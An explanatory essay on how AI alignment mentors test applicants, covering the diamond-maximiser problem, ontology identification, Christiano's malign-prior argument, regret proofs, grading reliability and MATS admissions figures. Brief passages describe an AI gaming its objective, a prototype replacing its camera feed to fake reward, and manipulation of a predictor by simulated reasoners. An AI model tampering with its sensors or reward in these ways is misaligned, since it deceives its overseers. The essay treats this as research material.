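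Diamond raises the same kind of question. Yudkowsky imagined an agent that learns about neutrons and has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. A rule that only compares the structure of two models can't reveal what the programmers would have wanted. The agent could ask them, but only if it can still identify them, which requires the meaning of "programmer" to carry over to the new ontology too.

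Yudkowsky also considered restricting the mixture to causal models, so that VALUE could search for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This fails if the simplest causal model of the world is a model of a computer running some other program, because VALUE would again have to search an unknown program for diamond.

### An agent inside its world

The loop in the pseudocode outputs actions and receives observations, but nothing in it represents the machine that runs it. A real computer is part of the world it models. *Embedded Agency* (2019) informally surveys the resulting obstacles. Two of them are that the agent's models must fit inside the environment they describe and that the agent must reason about itself as a physical system made of parts.

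The agent in the pseudocode might, for example, consider turning its own building into diamond. Every program in the mixture keeps predicting camera data after that point, because that is all these programs do. The agent can at most represent its own destruction as a long run of black frames during which its actions have no effect, and nothing it has observed would lead it to expect this.

The applicant who posted an answer to Problem 2 ran into the same difficulty in a different way. The applicant proposed simulating the future of the universe with an ordinary supercomputer in it, once for every possible setting of the supercomputer's memory, and then building the version that led to the most diamond. But an exact simulation of the present would have to include the infinite computer, which would itself be simulating the present, and so on forever. The applicant suggested sealing both computers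 in a box and leaving its contents out of the simulation until the box was opened.

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares had already divided this part of the question into a problem of induction (using sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent) and a problem of interaction (learning to achieve complex goals in that universe). MIRI announced that work in *New report* (2015), more than seven years before he and Hebbar set the diamond question. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have since developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy discussed as an approach to the induction problem in episode 14 of AXRP (2022).

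### Reasoners inside the mixture

Even with a perfect VALUE, the agent might act on bad predictions, and Paul Christiano argued that this is likely. The mixture includes short programs that simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent life may evolve in some of them. Its members might work out that someone elsewhere uses a mixture of programs to make important decisions, and guess which parts of their own universe supply the predictions. They could write an accurate copy of some camera's data there so that their program keeps its weight in the mixture, then change the data when a false prediction would benefit them most. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* states the argument more plainly.

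Whether it works depends on the lengths of the programs. An honest program needs the laws of physics plus enough extra bits to pick out one camera on one planet. The manipulators can choose a place in their universe that takes few bits to describe. If one civilisation in a thousand tries this, that adds about ten bits to their program, since 2^10 is about a thousand. Christiano supposed, for illustration, that reading data from a particular camera takes 1,000 bits and reading it from the most energetic events in the universe takes 600. With those figures and the ten extra bits, the manipulators' program would start with 2^390 times the weight of the honest one.

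One critic replied that beings inside a program can't observe how its output leaves their universe, so they could not know what to alter. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises another objection, that the mixture is uncomputable, so the beings could not run it or simulate anyone who did. Limiting the programs to *t* steps does not fully answer this, because running them all takes more than *t* steps and no single program could reproduce the whole mixture. The beings might still reason about it roughly, as Christiano did. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* moves partly towards Christiano's view from an earlier position that a good predictor should take such simulations seriously anyway, so they would not be an attack.

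### A vague answer and a concrete one

Two invented answers show why the mentors wanted pseudocode. In the first, which is vague, the computer builds a complete model of the universe from sensor data, learns the concept of diamond from many varied examples, and searches all plans for the one that produces the most diamond. The applicant warns that the AI might misunderstand the concept or game its objective, and recommends more examples and human oversight.

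The concrete answer is the scheme with classical atoms, including the line that counts type-6 atoms. The applicant adds that the scheme will fail if atoms turn out to have parts, because the agent will then believe that a giant computer made of atoms exists.

A mentor can't prove the vague answer wrong, but its phrase "learns the concept of diamond" stands in for the whole problem of ontology identification, and the mentor can't tell whether the applicant knows that. The concrete answer fails at a particular line, which the applicant has found. The applicant has also learned that a mixture of all programs includes the truth in a form that VALUE can't read, while a mixture of atomic universes is readable but leaves the truth out. Fixing either problem brings back the other, which gives the applicant a research question to work on next.

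The real answer about simulating every supercomputer is another of the concrete ones. The applicant listed eight problems with it and put the chance that it would work at no more than 15%. One was that the simulator's physics would be fixed once the search for a design began. A design that exploited undiscovered physics would then do badly in the simulation and be rejected. Yudkowsky's agent with its fixed atoms has a related weakness, but the applicant had worked out its effect on a different scheme.

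*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, by Alex Turner, describes a neural network that learns a concept of diamond early in training and is then rewarded for approaching diamonds in harder and harder tasks. Turner expected many of the details to be wrong but thought that making them up would expose the limits of Turner's knowledge. Soares responded much as the instructions would suggest. He called the proposal "admirably-concrete", then argued that the AI might come to value glittering things, or being near diamonds, and that its goals could change again once it began to reflect on them. He added that the problem was meant to teach people how to point a mind at a chosen target, which they would not learn from an AI that happened to make some diamond.

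Turner had not been aiming for a maximiser, and thought that MIRI had chosen the wrong problem. Turner considers an agent that maximises one simple quantity unnatural and extremely hard to build, and thinks that assuming unlimited computing power makes people focus too much on exhaustive search. If Turner is right, the diamond question selects people who reason well about a kind of agent that nobody is likely to build. Hebbar and Soares could reasonably have accepted this, since their stream studied thought that picks actions for their results, and the question tests reasoning about that. But a mentor with a different agenda should not use the question just because it is hard.

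### The strawberry problem

Akash Wasil, who reposted the problem set, also sought questions for a contest to find talented students. In *$500 bounty for alignment contest ideas*, Wasil and a colleague offered $20 for links to useful existing questions and $500 for a new one that met their criteria. One question they used as a model was Yudkowsky's strawberry problem, in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and then do nothing else.

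According to Soares, the strawberry problem captures two central challenges. First, the designers have to direct an AI at a goal of their choosing, and the AI has to be very capable because copying a strawberry cell by cell would take technology that nobody has. Second, they have to keep its side effects small and make sure people can shut it down. The diamond question contains only the first challenge, because a diamond maximiser never has to stop.

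Wasil and the colleague thought it would be a very good sign about someone's thinking if they noticed for themselves that these challenges made the problem hard. They hesitated to use the question as it stood because students might get lost in molecular biology, and because few answers short of solving alignment would be impressive. Hebbar and Soares's instructions deal with the second worry, since an applicant who doesn't find a working scheme can still hand in an impressive list of reasons why several schemes fail.

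One reader suggested a version for students in which researchers try to build an AI that makes paperclips. The first prototype becomes addicted to videos of people unboxing paperclips, and the second replaces its camera feed with an endless scroll of them. The researchers must get the AI to care about real paperclips. The reader called this "basically the diamond-maximizer problem" and thought the precise definition of diamond was a distraction, since even diamond becomes fuzzy at the quantum level. The story is easier for newcomers to follow, but it gives away the first difficulty, camera tampering, which a mentor might have wanted applicants to find themselves.

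### Recall and discovery

By 2022, the article *Ontology identification* covered camera tampering, the classical-atom agent, carbon-14 and Christiano's argument. An applicant who had read it could list them all without being able to find a new one, and a language model can now produce the same list.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose that, without reading the article, 90% of strong applicants and 10% of weak ones would notice the problem of finding diamond inside a program, so a strong applicant is nine times as likely to notice it. Now suppose that 60% of each group have read the article and that everyone who has read it mentions the problem. Then 96% of strong applicants and 64% of weak ones mention it, so a strong applicant is only 1.5 times as likely to do so.

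Recall has some value. A mentor saves weeks with a fellow who already knows the literature, and someone who understands it well enough to apply it has shown some ability. But a mentor testing whether applicants can find difficulties should give more credit for those specific to the applicant's own scheme. The need for a sealed box is a good example. The applicant had clearly read about related work, since they mentioned Kosoy's, but the need for a box came from the details of that particular simulation.

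A follow-up question could test this more directly. The one below is a suggestion and does not come from any mentor:

> Suppose the universe is an infinite grid running the Game of Life, and you know its rule. Your AI must maximise the number of blocks instead of diamonds. Which of your difficulties disappear, which remain, and is there a new one?

In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid is live or dead, and its next state depends only on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are live. A block is a square of four live cells surrounded by dead cells, and it stays unchanged unless something disturbs it. The problem of ontology identification largely disappears, because the designers can restrict the mixture to grids that follow the known rule, and they know what a block is in terms of cells. An applicant who says the AI may discover that blocks are made of something deeper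 is probably reciting a memorised answer.

The agent still has to find itself in the grid. Its own machinery consists of live cells that it could turn into blocks, so it needs to work out which cells it can't do without. A new difficulty is that an infinite grid may already contain infinitely many blocks, in which case every policy gets an infinite score and the loop can't choose between them. If the applicant suggests counting only the blocks within a certain distance, the mentor can ask what the agent would do with blocks just outside it. The agent would probably drag them in, which raises the count without making any new blocks.

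Some applicants will have a head start because they have read about infinite totals in ethics or decision theory. The mentor would also need a new variant for each cohort, because applicants share the questions they were asked.

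## Kosoy's mathematics problems

Vanessa Kosoy, another MATS mentor, gave applicants mathematics problems. Whether a proof has a gap doesn't depend on who reads it, so the result of a test like this should depend less on the mentor's opinions than the result of the diamond question. An answer to that question can be good even though the scheme in it fails, and the mentor has to judge how good it is.

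Kosoy works on the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. With such a theory, researchers could model an AI system and prove that its design is aligned within the model, much as cryptographers prove that a protocol is secure under stated assumptions. They would still have to check that the real system meets the assumptions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) starts from AIXI, the idealised agent behind the pseudocode for the diamond question, and sets out its faults. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, and it may do badly in its actual environment even though it does as well as possible on average over all computable environments. Much of the proposed research belongs to learning theory, the part of computer science that proves how quickly an algorithm can learn and how much data it needs.

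Kosoy also disputes Soares's view that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to the same programme helps little. According to Kosoy, the agenda has many different problems that people can work on in parallel. A mentor with such problems to hand out can make good use of someone who solves assigned problems, which may be why Kosoy's test was more like an exam than Hebbar and Soares's was.

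### What the stream asked for

Kosoy mentored in the winter of 2022-23 and joined the next winter's cohort at the last moment. According to MATS's listing for the stream, titled "Agent foundations", the ideal applicant has proved difficult original theorems, made a vague description of a mathematical idea rigorous, and written up mathematics in a "crisp, academic style". They can find relevant earlier work and fill gaps in their own knowledge, and they know the theory of computation, probability, topology and functional analysis. The only selection question was a linked set of mathematics problems.

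After applications closed, someone who had looked at the problems asked for a short overview of the intended approaches. They thought they could piece together tedious proofs for the first and third problems, with little generalizable insight, but they had no method for the second. They were curious what knowledge or skill the problems were meant to verify.

A tedious proof can mean that the solver missed a shorter one. Many problems have a long solution that goes through every case and a short one that depends on a good idea. A mentor can learn a lot from which one an applicant found, provided that applicants know a short proof counts for more. If there is no short solution, the problem mostly measures care and patience, which a theorist needs but which most people with a PhD in mathematics have already shown.

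The second problem raises a different concern, because applicants who can't solve it may have nothing to write. If five of a hundred applicants solve it and the rest leave it blank, a mentor with three places has nearly finished choosing. If nobody solves it, the mentor has to choose using only the other two problems.

### The programme planned for 2025

*Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, 2025) outlined a separate programme for that summer. Applicants would fill in a form, and in early April Kosoy would send them a test with several mathematics problems, with solutions due by 1 May. Kosoy expected to accept two to four people, typically PhD students or postdocs, who would receive a stipend from the end of May to the end of August. Applicants needed experience proving non-trivial original theorems. They could study the background mathematics using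 Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, which names textbooks and often their most important chapters.

One reader asked to see the list of projects before deciding, because the application took a fair amount of time. Kosoy added some examples. Interest was modest, and Kosoy asked people who had decided against applying why. Another reader had put off deciding until after a course on learning theory, which seemed connected to the programme because of its timing. None of this shows that the test put people off. Few people have proved original theorems and also want a career in alignment, so interest might have been modest without it. But the first reader had a point, since it is easier to ask people for several days of mathematics when they know what they would be working on.

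Kosoy cancelled the programme for lack of funding and directed people to PIBBSS, another fellowship. Kosoy's January 2026 advertisement for PIBBSS fellows listed nearly the same requirements, including the original theorems.

A bad choice does a lot of harm in a group this small. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy sought a grant to add a third researcher to a group of two, but raised nothing. Kosoy's three likely causes of failure included not finding a suitable researcher and hiring someone who turned out not to be skilled enough.

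### A small problem about regret

The problem below is an illustration adapted from an example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. It does not come from Kosoy's test, and it is much easier than anything a mentor would set for people with a PhD.

> An agent is in one of two environments and does not know which. In environment 1, action A earns 1 at every step and action B earns 0. In environment 2, the rewards are swapped. The agent's first choice is final. Its regret after T steps is what the right choice would have earned, minus what the agent earns on average. Prove that no agent can keep its regret below T/2 in both environments.

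The agent has observed nothing before its first choice, so it must choose A with the same probability, p, in both environments. In environment 1, it chooses wrongly with probability 1 − p and then loses 1 at every step, so its regret is (1 − p)T. In environment 2, its regret is pT. The two regrets add up to T, so the larger is at least T/2. An agent that flips a fair coin has a regret of exactly T/2 in both environments, so T/2 is the best possible lower bound.

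The proof depends on its first sentence, and a grader can see at once whether an applicant has it. A weak answer might say that the agent can't know where it is and will therefore be wrong half the time, but an agent that always chooses A is never wrong in environment 1. Another applicant might assume that the agent simply picks A or B, and show that its regret is T in one of the environments. That is correct for such agents but leaves out those that choose at random, which can halve the worst-case regret. Both mistakes are easy to point out, and the applicant could not reasonably dispute either.

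A better applicant may go on to ask which assumption would make learning possible again. Here are some candidates, with the regret in the worse environment after a million steps:

| Assumption | What the agent does | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| The first choice is final | Flips a coin | 500,000 |
| It first gets one hint, which is right 90% of the time | Follows the hint | 100,000 |
| It can wait, earning nothing, and gets another such hint at each step | Waits for 21 independent hints and follows the majority | About 22 |
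| It can change its choice at any time | Tries A, and switches if that earns nothing | 1 |

A single hint only improves the agent's odds, and its regret still grows in proportion to T. With repeated hints, its regret per step falls towards zero, and the number of hints it needs grows roughly with the logarithm of T. This works only because waiting is safe. Kosoy proposes a research direction based on the same principle, in which an agent starts with some actions it knows are safe and uses them to discover others.

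The last row gives the standard assumption in this part of learning theory. If the agent needs d steps to undo its choice and earns nothing meanwhile, its regret is at most d + 1. Kosoy calls an irreversible mistake a trap, and the usual guarantees apply only to environments without traps. Kosoy objects that the real world has plenty of them, such as cliffs.

A mentor could then ask the applicant whether ruling out traps is enough. Kosoy's counterexample is an agent that earns a reward only after entering a password. The agent can start again after every mistake, so it never gets stuck, but a password of 20 binary digits has 1,048,576 possible values, and trying them one by one takes about half a million attempts on average. No agent can learn this environment quickly, even though its description is short.

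A mentor learns more about an applicant from these questions than from the proof. The proof establishes only that the agent fails, while an applicant who goes further has begun to doubt the requirement that it succeed in both environments. Kosoy makes the same diagnosis, attributing the difficulty to the way researchers usually define a guarantee rather than to the agent. An applicant may have read all this in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, so a mentor would need an example that isn't there.

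### How far graders agree

Mathematicians seem fairly confident when they only have to decide whether a proof is correct. The judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of AI-written proofs, marked proofs correct or incorrect and flagged fewer than 3% as uncertain. But confident judges may still disagree with each other, and these judges could decline to grade proofs they found too convoluted.

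*IMProofBench* (2025), a test of AI systems on research-level proofs, directly measured agreement between graders. Several people independently graded answers to 18 questions, giving 144 pairs of judgments to compare. Graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic and 68.9% on whether it showed mathematical insight. On an overall progress grade from 0 to 3, they gave the same grade 56.2% of the time and came within one point 89.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.40. Mentors who mark their own problems would probably do better, since they know the material better than these graders did.

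Marking students' work is no easier. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, four mathematicians scored seven undergraduate proofs of elementary theorems on a 10-point scale. Their scores for more than half of the proofs differed by at least 3 points. They had to decide how serious each error was and what thinking had led to it, which a mentor also wants to know about an applicant's errors.

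Discussion can settle many of these differences. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts separately graded 108 solutions and then discussed their disagreements. Even with a marking scheme, they differed slightly over partly correct proofs, but they resolved these differences. A mentor who marks alone doesn't have this check.

Marks on a proof test are most reliable when solutions are complete, but a hard test produces few complete solutions. If most applicants submit partial proofs, the mentor has to compare those, and the marks may be little more reliable than marks for an essay. Easier problems would produce more complete solutions but wouldn't distinguish the best applicants.

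### Mathcamp's quiz

Mathcamp, a summer programme for secondary-school students, relies on partial work much more openly. Mathcamp's *The Qualifying Quiz* says the programme writes a new entrance exam each year because its admissions committee wants to get to know candidates through their mathematical writing rather than test scores. Mathcamp's *Instructions* (2026) says that correct answers alone count for very little. Partial solutions, conjectures, methods, elegance and clarity all count. Mathcamp has sometimes admitted people who could do only half of the problems, and occasionally people who did fewer.

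One of the six problems in Mathcamp's *The 2026 Quiz Problems* (2026) is a good model for setting problems with checkable partial answers. Applicants join copies of a curved shape into a larger figure and try to maximize the ratio of the number of copies to the length of the figure's boundary. They report the best ratio they can achieve and the lowest upper bound they can prove, even if the two differ. A grader can check each bound as strictly as a complete proof and compare applicants by how close together their bounds are. A theory mentor could do the same with the regret problem by asking for the best upper and lower bounds when the agent has to pay for unreliable hints.

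In 2026 Mathcamp also began collecting scratchwork, including mistakes and ideas that went nowhere. Applicants upload it as they work and should not tidy it up. Hebbar and Soares wanted failed ideas too, but their applicants could write them up at the end, when a muddled search is easy to present as an orderly one. Mathcamp also requires a list of the resources used for each problem. Its *Policy on Getting Help* allows textbooks and reference sites but forbids AI tools and any feedback on a draft. MIT PRIMES, which runs research projects for school students, also wanted proofs and partial solutions in its *PRIMES Math Problem Set* (2021).

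Mathcamp's graders see an applicant's number and learn the name only later. There is some evidence that this matters. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, gave nine mathematicians six arguments presented as the work of either fellow mathematicians or undergraduates. The mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author. A mentor who reads a solution next to a list of publications may well do the same, and could easily avoid it by hiding the applicant's identity. This would work less well for essays on alignment, because in a small field a reader can often guess who holds which view.

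### Choosing the definition

Mathcamp gives its applicants the definitions they need, as proof problems usually do, but this leaves out a large part of research. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own work as a trial for AI systems, which can now prove many well-formed statements. They described proving such a statement as the final and most measurable stage of mathematical research. In their view, most of the important parts are working out the question and developing a framework for answering it. Grigori Perelman, for example, could prove the Poincaré conjecture only after William Thurston had developed a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a new kind of dynamics for them.

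Kosoy's agenda contains both sorts of work. One research direction calls for an algorithm whose regret stays within a bound that depends on the environment's size and on how long it takes to get from one state to another. Kosoy has already defined the environments, so a capable outsider could start immediately. Another direction calls for a language for describing structured environments, rich enough for the real world but simple enough to plan in. Kosoy offers several starting points for this language and says that the answer may combine some of them.

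The projects planned for 2025 were nearer to the second sort. Participants would typically take an existing idea from the agenda and explain it in more detail or more rigorously than anyone had yet, "possibly proving some basic mathematical results". The test would therefore have measured a skill that the projects needed only some of the time. It was still useful, since a person who can't follow or repair a proof would struggle with this work. Kosoy's 2023 requirements did include experience of making vague ideas rigorous, but a publication is weak evidence of that experience, because a supervisor may have chosen the definitions before the applicant arrived. Making vague ideas rigorous is probably also a rarer skill than proving theorems, since mathematics students spend years proving statements that somebody else has formulated and seldom formulate their own.

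A mentor could test it with the same two environments. Suppose applicants receive only the sentence "An agent should not be blamed for failing to learn what nobody could have learned" and have to turn it into a definition. One applicant subtracts the unavoidable T/2 from the agent's regret in its worse environment. This gives a perfect score to the agent that flips a coin, but a bad score to an agent that picks A because it has good reason to think environment 1 is far more likely. Another applicant counts only losses that the agent could still have avoided after its first choice. That excuses both agents, but it also excuses an agent that ignores a warning sign and walks off a cliff, because it can't avoid any of the loss after that.

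Neither definition is right, and the mentor would learn most from whether applicants found these cases for themselves. Two graders could easily disagree about which answer was better, though, so the marks would be less reliable than marks for a proof. The definition problem might still be worth using. Suppose the proof problem has a reliability of 0.81 and the definition problem 0.49. Suppose also that the quality of later research, measured perfectly, correlates at 0.3 with true skill at proving and at 0.5 with true skill at defining. Each test's validity is the correlation times the square root of the reliability, which gives 0.27 for the proof problem and 0.35 for the definition problem. These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If skill at proving correlated at 0.4 instead, the proof problem would have a validity of 0.36, and a mentor might as well choose whichever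 problem was quicker to mark.

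## Choosing on past writing: the MATS theory track in 2026

Mentors may not need to set a problem to find out whether an applicant can turn a vague idea into a definition, because some applicants have already done so in a paper, thesis or blog post. For the theory track of its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS asked for independence, fluency in some kind of formal reasoning (such as proofs, probability or type theory) and the ability to write clearly about abstract ideas. Strong applicants had come from mathematics, theoretical computer science, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economic theory. MATS cared less about an applicant's field than about a demonstrated ability to do hard formal work, ideally with "written output we can read".

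A reader can check the proofs in an applicant's past paper and judge whether the explanations are clear. The applicant's independence is harder to judge, because a finished paper rarely records who thought of the question. MATS preferred written work but did not require it, and its theory mentors differed in how much they relied on it.

### Demski's product rule

Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, leads the stream on when one reasoner should trust another. Demski holds that a safety technique is only as good as the argument for its safety, so researchers must track their assumptions and connect them rigorously. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, fellows need to be able to read and write proofs and have some fluency in probability and expected utility theory. Demski would also like them to know updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen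 before making any observations. Logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, matters less.

Demski describes fit as "roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Suppose a mentor scores both skills from 0 to 10. One applicant gets 8 for philosophy and 2 for mathematics, and another gets 5 for each. Both totals are 10, but the products are 16 and 25, so the balanced applicant is the better fit. Multiplying the skills makes sense if each is worth more to someone who also has the other. A fellow who chooses good assumptions but can't prove anything from them has no result, and a correct proof from badly chosen assumptions may have nothing to do with trust.

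Small errors in the weaker score have a large effect on the product. If the one-sided applicant's mathematics score could be off by one point either way, the product could range from 8 to 24. The same uncertainty for the balanced applicant gives a range of 20 to 30. A mentor therefore has to measure a one-sided applicant's weaker skill carefully, but past writing is least likely to show that skill. A philosopher's essays may contain no proofs, and the mentor would learn more from a short mathematics problem.

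The product also depends on where the scale starts. If the mentor adds 10 to every score, perhaps because even weak applicants know far more than most people, the products become 18 × 12 = 216 and 15 × 15 = 225, nearly a tie. Adding the same number to every score never changes the order of the sums.

Demski does not apply the rule strictly. An applicant with great philosophical depth and almost no mathematics "could be an OK fit", though they would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs. A deep mathematician with no philosophy could also be acceptable but might not understand which assumptions and theorems are useful. If the scores start at zero, strictly multiplying them would rule out both applicants. The allowance for philosophers is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that fellows can write proofs, so Demski probably means the product as a rough statement of preference.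 One-sided fellows might be more useful in a group. In the two-hour group meeting that Demski's stream holds each week by default, a philosopher and a mathematician could make up for each other's gaps if each understands enough of the other's work to notice mistakes.

### What other theory mentors looked for

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for ways to estimate how a neural network will behave by analysing its structure instead of running it on many random inputs. Some fellows devise estimation methods, while others look for counterexamples to proposed methods. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* gives the essential background as that of a strong undergraduate in mathematics, physics or computer science at a top-20 university. Applicants also need "mathematical maturity", which usually means the ability to follow and construct unfamiliar arguments without a set procedure. ARC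 wanted people who might join it full time by September 2027.

ARC also preferred applicants who could do productive research "in the absence of formal problem statements", an ability that published papers seldom show. A London stream on related questions had almost the same criteria. According to MATS, its mentor planned to let fellows try several problems and expected them to settle on one by the third week. This would let the mentor see how each fellow handled a loosely defined problem, but only after admitting them.

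Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland put the most weight on publications. They work on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* says that the two mentors look by default for "evidence of research ability in the form of publications". Applicants on the theoretical side needed research experience in a field like mathematics or theoretical physics, but could leave the background reading on singular learning theory until they had passed the first round. A paper on pure geometry would therefore have counted. It would show that the applicant can finish a piece of research, though not whether they can tell which questions matter for AI safety. MATS listed this stream on the theory track in May 2026 but not in a later version of the list, so it may not have taken any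 theory fellows that autumn.

Patrick Butlin, a philosopher at Eleos AI, supervises work on AI welfare and on what a being needs to matter morally. On his MATS page, *Patrick Butlin*, he asks for applicants who already "have ideas about these topics" and can work independently, with a strong background in a relevant area such as ethics or the science of consciousness. An applicant can explain an idea in a paragraph without having published anything. But the applicant may have borrowed the idea, so a mentor would learn more by raising an objection and seeing how the applicant responds.

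Richard Ngo, whose stream studies how agents model, threaten and merge with one another, required no specific qualifications. He wanted "very clear and curious thinking" and was open to many ways of showing it. This helps outsiders, but they have to guess what to send. A mathematician with four papers and no interest in philosophy might have looked excellent to Murfet and Hoogland, acceptable to Demski and unsuitable to Butlin.

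### What theory applicants had to do

The autumn theory track does not seem to have had a standard test. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by someone who applied to both the empirical and theory tracks, describes a coding test and a test of research taste, both only for the empirical track. The summer was much the same. MATS's *D4 — Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* lists two work tests for that cohort, one for empirical applicants and one in policy writing.

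MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists interviews, work tests and writing samples as possible extras, depending on the track, stream and mentor, but MATS did not specify which theory mentors used them. The applicant to both tracks answered 14 questions for nine streams, with about 320 words for each answer. The most common question asked them to discuss a research direction that interested them. The applicant believed that one of these essays was the main reason they got their only interview, with OpenAI's safety team, which later accepted them. They did not separate the theory streams' questions from the others, so their account is little help in judging how hard the theorists' questions were. But it suggests that mentors used past writing alongside new answers.

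Theory applicants for the cohort starting in January 2027 had no standard test either, apart from the short reasoning test that everyone took. Streams and applicants rank each other, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to send each successful applicant a single offer. A theory mentor can lose a first choice to an empirical stream, so they need to read enough applications carefully to rank some substitutes.

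The most recent figures for the track come from summer 2026, in MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

| Stage | Theory | Empirical |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 687 | 1,683 |
| Passed the first screen | 600 | 1,592 |
| Went on to apply to streams | 229 | 638 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 75 | 147 |
| Received an offer | 36 | 107 |

MATS said that theory applicants passed most stages at higher rates than empirical applicants. Its figures show this at only one stage, where streams ranked 33% of the remaining theory applicants and 23% of the empirical ones. Overall, 5.2% of theory applicants and 6.4% of empirical applicants received offers.

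Even these percentages don't show how hard it was to join a theory stream, because applicants could choose several tracks and MATS counted them in each. Of the 126 people who received offers from any stream, 107 had chosen the empirical track and 19 had not. So at least 17 of the 36 people in the theory column had also chosen the empirical track, and their offers may have come from empirical streams. The number of new theory fellows could therefore have been well below 36.

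### Old work or a new task

Reading applicants' past writing has clear advantages over setting a task. Applicants spend no extra time, and the mentor can see the result of weeks or months of effort. A theorist may have to work with a definition for a month, discover that it is wrong and replace it, and may have to do this several times, but a ten-hour test is too short for doing it even once.

But reading sixty papers at forty minutes each would take a mentor forty hours, compared with ten hours for sixty short answers at ten minutes each. A busy mentor will be tempted to count publications instead. Counting publications leaves part of the decision to journal referees, who judged whether the work was good mathematics, not whether its author would be good at alignment research.

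Counting publications also favours people with free time, supervisors and co-authors. Suppose one applicant wrote three papers during a four-year doctorate, on questions a supervisor suggested. Another has a full-time job and spent twenty weekends writing a ten-page note on a question they found themselves. The first has the better publication record, but the second has given stronger evidence of independence, which MATS calls essential. A set task gives both the same question and the same help, though a student can still find ten free hours more easily than someone with a job and children.

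References can help with joint papers. The MATS Residency, a separate programme, asks for one representative work sample and lets referees confirm what an applicant contributed to a team's work. A mentor could also ask applicants to add a paragraph about who proposed the question, which definitions they changed and how long the work took. In an interview, the mentor or a colleague could remove one assumption from the applicant's theorem and ask what fails. Someone who understood the proof should be able to say something useful within minutes, and the question gives no advantage to people who have read more about alignment.

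Asking for past work spares applicants extra effort only if they would have done that work anyway. MATS advises applicants to publish blog posts and research findings to build a track record and cultivate references. Anyone who does this to get in may spend far longer than they would on a ten-hour test, although other people may benefit from what they write. Mentors also can't easily tell how much help an applicant had with an old post from a friend or a language model. MATS does not allow applicants to use language models for the application itself.

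### Dovetail's paid proposal

The leader of Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, concluded in *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that writing skill is largely independent of research skill. If that is right, mentors who choose applicants for their prose will miss some good researchers. But the conclusion rests on thin evidence from two small groups. The four fellows in the second group had produced only small original results after about three months, so there was little research to compare with their writing. Their output also included four explanations of existing ideas, so writing was a large part of their work.

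The leader received 14 applications for that fellowship, interviewed four people and accepted three, who joined one person from an earlier project. Some of the other applicants had no real interest in agent foundations, had interests too far from the leader's or knew too little mathematics. The leader also turned down people who were too advanced to benefit from the mentoring. A mentor who selected only by mathematics test scores would have chosen them.

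Dovetail also gives applicants a work test. In 2026, applicants first had a 20-minute conversation and then an hour-long interview, in which they worked out some possible projects with Dovetail. They then spent roughly six to ten hours reading, thinking and writing a detailed proposal, for which Dovetail paid them £200. That is about £20 to £33 an hour, compared with the £30 an hour Dovetail paid fellows. In 2025, Dovetail also held a second hour-long interview about the proposal.

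One of Dovetail's 2025 example projects starts from a theorem that any policy that achieves every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment. The fellow's task is to find a more plausible set of goals for which this is still true. Nobody would expect an applicant to finish in ten hours, but a good proposal could remove the unrealistic goals and find the first step of the proof that no longer works. This tests both skills in Demski's product, because the applicant has to judge which goals are plausible and follow the proof.

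Since each topic comes out of an interview, applicants can't prepare an answer in advance or copy each other's, but their proposals are also harder to compare. This matters little with four candidates, but a mentor with sixty would have trouble ranking them and would owe £12,000. It is also very early to judge someone in this field after ten hours. Dovetail estimates that people need about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how the ideas relate to its research problems, and it described the whole ten-week fellowship in 2025 as an extended work trial.

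### Iliad and PIBBSS

Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, asks for much less at the start. For its fellowships beginning in October, November and December 2026, it used a single application form that took about ten minutes. Applicants can't show much in ten minutes beyond what is on their CVs. In reply to questions, Iliad's organisers also told people interested in its programmes that they could wait to apply if their CVs were about to become significantly stronger.

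Iliad can learn more about some applicants through the Iliad Intensive, a taught course in technical alignment. Iliad's *Announcing* says the course selects students for technical excellence in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science, and that those who do very well may go on to the fellowship. Their teachers will have seen how they learn unfamiliar material, which a CV or an old paper can't show. But the course takes far more of an applicant's time than any work test, so it makes sense only for people who would want to take it anyway.

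Iliad ran its summer 2026 fellowship with PrincInt (formerly PIBBSS). Neither organisation seems to have published a work test or problem set for these programmes. An earlier joint programme, *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, paid researchers $6,000 to $15,000 for six weeks spent mainly developing a research proposal. Dovetail's applicants have at most about ten hours to write their research proposals.

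## Nanda's research task and trial phase

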